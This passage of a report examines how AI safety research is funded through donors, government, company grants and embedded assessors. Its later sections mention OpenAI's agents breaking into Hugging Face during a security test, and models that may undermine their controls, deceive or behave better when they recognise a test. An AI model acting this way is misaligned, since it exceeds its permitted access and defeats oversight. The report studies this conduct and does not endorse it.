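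Concentration also affects which questions researchers ask. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which collects the views of experts on AI safety and ethics, says that a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. It argues that past grant programmes have mainly favoured technical work, especially alignment, and that prominent researchers at elite universities and large laboratories often prefer such methods. Its two examples are an OpenAI programme and Britain's Alignment Project, so the problem is not limited to private donors. But Coefficient's largest named grants fit the pattern, and NSF has cut social science more than any other subject. A group that runs long experiments on how chatbots affect their users could lose its federal grant and find few AI safety donors willing to fund its next experiment.

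Every funder has an agenda, including NSF, whose safety programme favoured robots and formal guarantees. But a researcher who dislikes NSF's agenda can object to Congress, and one who loses a government grant for political reasons can sometimes go to court. Judge Lin restored University of California grants partly because the First Amendment bars the government from punishing people for their viewpoints, but it does not restrict private donors. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommended grant after learning of a researcher's public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". It was free to do so, and the researcher presumably had no right of appeal.

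SFF has tried to spread its funding decisions among more people. In 2026 it used twelve recommenders, divided into three tracks with different priorities. Donors can also have proposals peer reviewed, as in the partnership between Open Philanthropy and NSF, but this gives up most of the speed of philanthropic funding.

Funders' financial interests are a further worry in evaluation research. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, so a laboratory that tests OpenAI's models would have reason to ask how much independence a grant allowed. Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies. To try to avoid a similar conflict, it normally donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it has no stake in firms its policy grants might affect.

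Donors are also exposed to politics. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a higher tax on large foundations, with a top rate of 10% for those with more than $5 billion, but Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the final bill left it out. The bill did raise the tax on the investment income of the richest universities, which leaves them less to spend on bridge funding. Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND had already drawn political attention in 2023, when members of both parties questioned NIST's plans. A foundation in that position can still fund whom it likes, but it may avoid a laboratory whose work on elections or misinformation would bring it another round of letters from Congress.

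## Company money as a replacement

In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit arm gave 12 universities nearly $4.7 million for alignment research. AI companies also offer academics computing credits, access to models, short fellowships and jobs. Some of their money has gone to subjects that NSF's safety programme left out, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities. But many of the awards last a year or less, and the companies hire many of the people universities need to do the research. In late 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders assess their safety work from the inside, they chose specialist organisations rather than universities.

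### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to study how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Later that year, the company and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for outside research on the same problem. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes awards of $100,000 to $2 million for academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could win a one-year $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised a decision within four weeks of the deadline.

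Unlike companies, American nonprofits have to publish their research grants. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists 13 Superalignment grants to universities, totaling $4,677,000. Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley received $950,000 each, while Stanford, Harvard and Princeton received between $420,000 and $524,000. The other eight grants ranged from $102,000 to $230,000. Two were for exactly $150,000, so they may have been student fellowships. The median grant was $200,000, which would pay for the four students in the hypothetical laboratory for about 13 months if the university charged no overhead.

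Much of this money may have come from Schmidt. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half of the $10 million came from Schmidt Futures, his philanthropic organisation. This fits the tax return, which shows that OpenAI's nonprofit received just over $5 million in contributions in 2023 and only $4,433 in 2024. The return does not name the donors, but if the $5 million was Schmidt's, it would have covered every Superalignment grant on the list. OpenAI may have paid its own share through its commercial arm, which publishes no such list.

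OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. The return does not list the months of the payments, but universities clearly still received substantial sums that year. But the grants do not seem to have become a regular programme. A professor who started an alignment project with $200,000 in 2024 would probably have needed a new sponsor by 2026, when NSF was making far fewer awards.

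OpenAI later helped fund Britain's Alignment Project, partly because the British institute already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. That October they started the AI Safety Fund with four philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund is worth more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which is about half the planned budget of NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. OpenAI's nonprofit contributed $1 million in 2024.

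The fund began its first round of grants in April 2024. In the second, 11 winners from more than 100 applicants shared just over $5 million, or roughly $455,000 each. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists four universities among them:

- The University of Illinois is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.
- Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI.
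- The California Institute of Technology is using AI to detect biological threats based on proteins.
- The University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents might use sanctions to regulate each other.

The first two projects help measure dangerous abilities, which very few academic papers do and which DARPA's AI Forge largely leaves out. Companies have reason to pay for such tests because they need to know what their models could help an attacker do. In this area, company money has added research that universities were struggling to fund in other ways.

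The fund was slow to award grants. Its call for proposals closed in January 2025, and the forum announced the winners that December. They had already received their grants by then, so some may have waited less than 11 months. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation that had run the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, which probably added to the delay. The forum now manages the fund and plans to spend what remains on "narrowly-scoped" projects that address urgent problems. A university group could win one of these grants, but it could not plan a five-year research programme around them.

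### What companies offer now

Newer programmes offer more computing and model access, and several do not pay for students at all.

| Programme | Started | What it offers | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NextGenAI (OpenAI) | March 2025 | $50 million in grants, computing and model access | 15 founding academic partners; not specific to safety |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | September 2026 | Stipend, model access and technical support | Six months |
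| Thinking Machines Lab grants | August 2026 | Up to $50,000 in credits | Safety research on open-weight models |
| Mace AI fellowship | Autumn 2026 | Support for one doctoral student at Virginia | One academic year, renewable |

NextGenAI is the largest of these programs. OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research* notes that OpenAI launched it while the Trump administration was reportedly firing AI experts at the NSF. It also supports medicine, education and other subjects, so a safety group has to compete with the rest of its university for a share.

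The OpenAI fellowship is open to outside researchers, engineers and practitioners who want to study subjects such as robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). It could help a postdoc through a funding gap, but a doctoral student would need other funding after six months. Anthropic runs a similar fellowship and gives some outside safety researchers free use of its models. Google DeepMind helped run the Schmidt Sciences call on multi-agent safety, whose terms were closer to those of an ordinary research grant.

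Credits mainly help a group that already has its researchers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests questions to study with the company's model-training service, such as whether researchers can improve a model's ability to defend computers without also making it better at attacking them. The maximum award of $50,000 is two and a half times what the hypothetical laboratory spent each year on computing and travel. But a professor can't pay a student with credits, so they wouldn't have kept the two students who left that laboratory after its grant ended.

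The OpenAI Foundation could eventually give far more than any of these programmes. It expects to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes within a year, and it has promised $25 billion in the longer term for life sciences and AI resilience, which includes model safety. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, but that the foundation now sees alignment as "only one part of the puzzle". The foundation wants to support both alignment research and independent institutions that evaluate models.

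The OpenAI Foundation has told university biologists more about its plans than it has told safety researchers. In September 2026, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen) announced more than $125 million for nonprofits and universities that create or preserve scientific data, and described some of the projects. By November, the foundation had not published a comparable list for model safety. But Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, joined its board in September, so the subject may get more attention.

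### The search for sponsors

Peter Stone, who heads the school of computing at the University of Texas at Austin, still applies to NSF but is increasingly approaching companies, including Lockheed Martin and Honda (Deng, 2026, *Scientists Scramble for Private Cash in Response to Fresh Funding Turbulence*). He is also looking at foundations, and his research benefits from the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. One study he hopes to fund would examine how driverless vehicles in the same fleet could learn from each other's mistakes.

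That is safety research under the definition NSF used in 2023, and a carmaker has an obvious interest in it. Researchers who study robots or vehicles can approach dozens of manufacturers, but a group that studies deception in language models has far fewer potential sponsors, most of which make the models it wants to test. Stone said his group had always tried to diversify its funding and was now doing so more, but he still found it "difficult to plan for the future".

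The University of Virginia has found a smaller sponsor in Mace AI, a company that tests AI agents for businesses. Mace AI is funding a doctoral student for the 2026–27 academic year in Chirag Agarwal's laboratory, which studies interpretability and other aspects of AI safety (Mace AI, 2026). The company can renew the fellowship, but one year covers only about a fifth of a doctorate. Greg Frank, a co-founder, said the company wanted a university to do the work because other people should be able to inspect and verify methods for assessing safety. OpenAI's Superalignment programme had already given $200,000 to Virginia and $180,000 to Texas in 2024.

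Unrestricted gifts may be more useful in an emergency than sponsored projects. Bradley Moore, an oceanographer at the University of California, San Diego, used royalties and discretionary money from companies to keep going when his federal payments were late. He had saved that money in better years, which a new professor could not have done. His team still shrank from 18 people to 12, and he hired one postdoc instead of his usual four.

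### Grants and hiring

Companies that fund university research also compete with universities for the people their grants support. The 2024 edition of Stanford's *AI Index* reports that 71% of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, while 20% went into academia. In 2011, about 41% went into each. Only 7% of new AI faculty came from industry in 2022, down from 13% in 2019. These figures cover all of AI and predate the federal cuts, which have probably made university jobs less attractive.

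Universities exist partly to train people, so a graduate who joins a company isn't necessarily a loss. Many of these graduates keep working on safety, often with better equipment. Universities lose more when a student leaves before finishing or a professor leaves altogether, since a professor may train a dozen more researchers over a career. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, by Gofman and Jin, found that after AI professors left for companies, students from their former universities founded fewer AI start-ups. Start-ups are an imperfect measure of research skill, but the result suggests that departing professors take knowledge that their colleagues cannot easily replace.

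At $45,000 per student per year, $4.7 million in Superalignment grants would support about 20 doctorates, and fewer after universities paid for overhead, computing and professors' time. If OpenAI and its competitors hired even a few senior alignment professors in the same period, universities could have lost as much future training capacity as the grants paid for. Nobody seems to have counted such moves in safety research, so the net effect is uncertain. Companies probably take more academic capacity than they add, however, because the grants were small and temporary while their demand for researchers is large and lasting.

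Some academics hold positions at both a university and an AI company. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, sits on OpenAI's board and chairs the committee that oversees its safety and security measures. Joint positions keep experienced people on campus and let them learn how companies work, but the university has to manage the conflicts of interest.

### Who chooses the questions

A company can shape research by choosing what to fund. The Superalignment call listed interpretability, honesty, robustness and several ways of supervising models more capable than their users. These are important subjects, and OpenAI's own team was working on some of them. But the call did not list bias or misinformation, which companies seldom study. Babina and colleagues found a similar shift towards sponsors' interests in other sciences, although it appeared mainly in patents.

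The clearest evidence on sponsors' influence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, found that drug and device studies were about 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results if the manufacturer sponsored them. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. AI companies have less to gain from a typical academic paper because they do not need one to sell a model. The comparison is closer for evaluation research, where a laboratory may be testing its sponsor's product.

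Good contracts can reduce the problem. In November 2026 OpenAI promised $2 million to a research network that studies AI's effects on children. The teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). These terms are better than those of the partnerships Strauss and colleagues described. The promise also shows that companies sometimes pay for research on social effects. But a contract covers only the current grant, and a professor who hopes for another may still hesitate to embarrass the sponsor.

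An independent intermediary can also help protect research from company interference, so the change at the AI Safety Fund is a little worrying. Meridian was the intermediary between the companies and the researchers until 2025, and now the companies' own industry body runs the fund. Nothing suggests that this body has interfered with any research, but applicants have lost one safeguard.

Philanthropy can pay for scrutiny that a company would be unlikely to commission. Redwood Research, which depends on funding from Coefficient Giving, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. However, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of such philanthropy, which could reach $40 billion a year, depends on two companies listing their shares. Future donors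 may be free to criticise AI companies, but they may also be much poorer if those companies do badly.

Access to models can also become political. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop some limits on military use of its models. There is no clear sign that the dispute interrupted university safety research. It could have disrupted a laboratory that used Anthropic's models for a defense contract, because switching models partway through a study might mean repeating the experiments.

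### Assessors inside the companies

Most university evaluators test a model after its release, through the same service that customers use. In October 2026 Anthropic gave much more access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* explains that six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

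OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the company's controls. The team will study training, testing and internal use, and it is allowed to tell the public what conditions and limits it worked under. Readers need to know what the assessors were unable to see before they can judge a reassuring report. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with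 OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

These terms are weaker than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR found the pilot much more restrictive in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's commitment, but praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

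Even so, the assessors have both inside access and a negotiated right to publish, a combination university groups rarely get. Academics who test a public model can usually publish freely but cannot see how the company trained it, while those who get deeper access through a partnership often need the company's permission to publish. Universities can cite the assessors' arrangement as a precedent in their own negotiations.

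Universities may find it hard to take part in the same way. An assessor can send full-time employees to work on site for weeks or months, while a professor would have to take doctoral students away from their theses for results that the company might redact or delay. Academics are involved indirectly. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose computing Open Philanthropy paid for, co-founded Transluce, which suggests that academics who want this kind of access may find it easier to get through a separate organisation.

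### Whether the field still needs universities

Some of the most serious risks may be visible only from inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Risk also depends on how the company monitors its systems, which an outsider cannot observe. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use.

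Companies also have most of the computing power. If they have the newest models and the best-paid researchers too, a donor might reasonably conclude that $1 million would do more good at an embedded assessor than at a university. Apollo benefits from this argument because it sells its expertise as an assessor, but the argument is persuasive for one important job, checking whether a particular company is handling a particular model safely.

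This argument is much less persuasive for research on methods. A student can study how to detect deception in an open-weight model, whose internal workings anyone can examine, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment. Results from a smaller or older model may not carry over to the newest ones, but results that only one company's staff can check are also hard to rely on. Frank made a similar point about Mace AI's own field when he said that "safety should belong to everybody".

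Embedded assessors also need the company's invitation. OpenAI could decline to renew a six-week or four-month pilot, and the assessors may think about that when they write their reports. A tenured professor who works with open models needs no company's permission and can spend years on a question that no sponsor likes, as long as someone funds the students.

Companies and assessors also depend on universities for staff. Fellowships can retrain an experienced engineer in six months, but they cannot easily replace the five years a doctoral student spends learning to choose a research problem and work through repeated failures. Fewer students have started doctorates recently, so companies and assessors will probably have fewer recruits around 2030.
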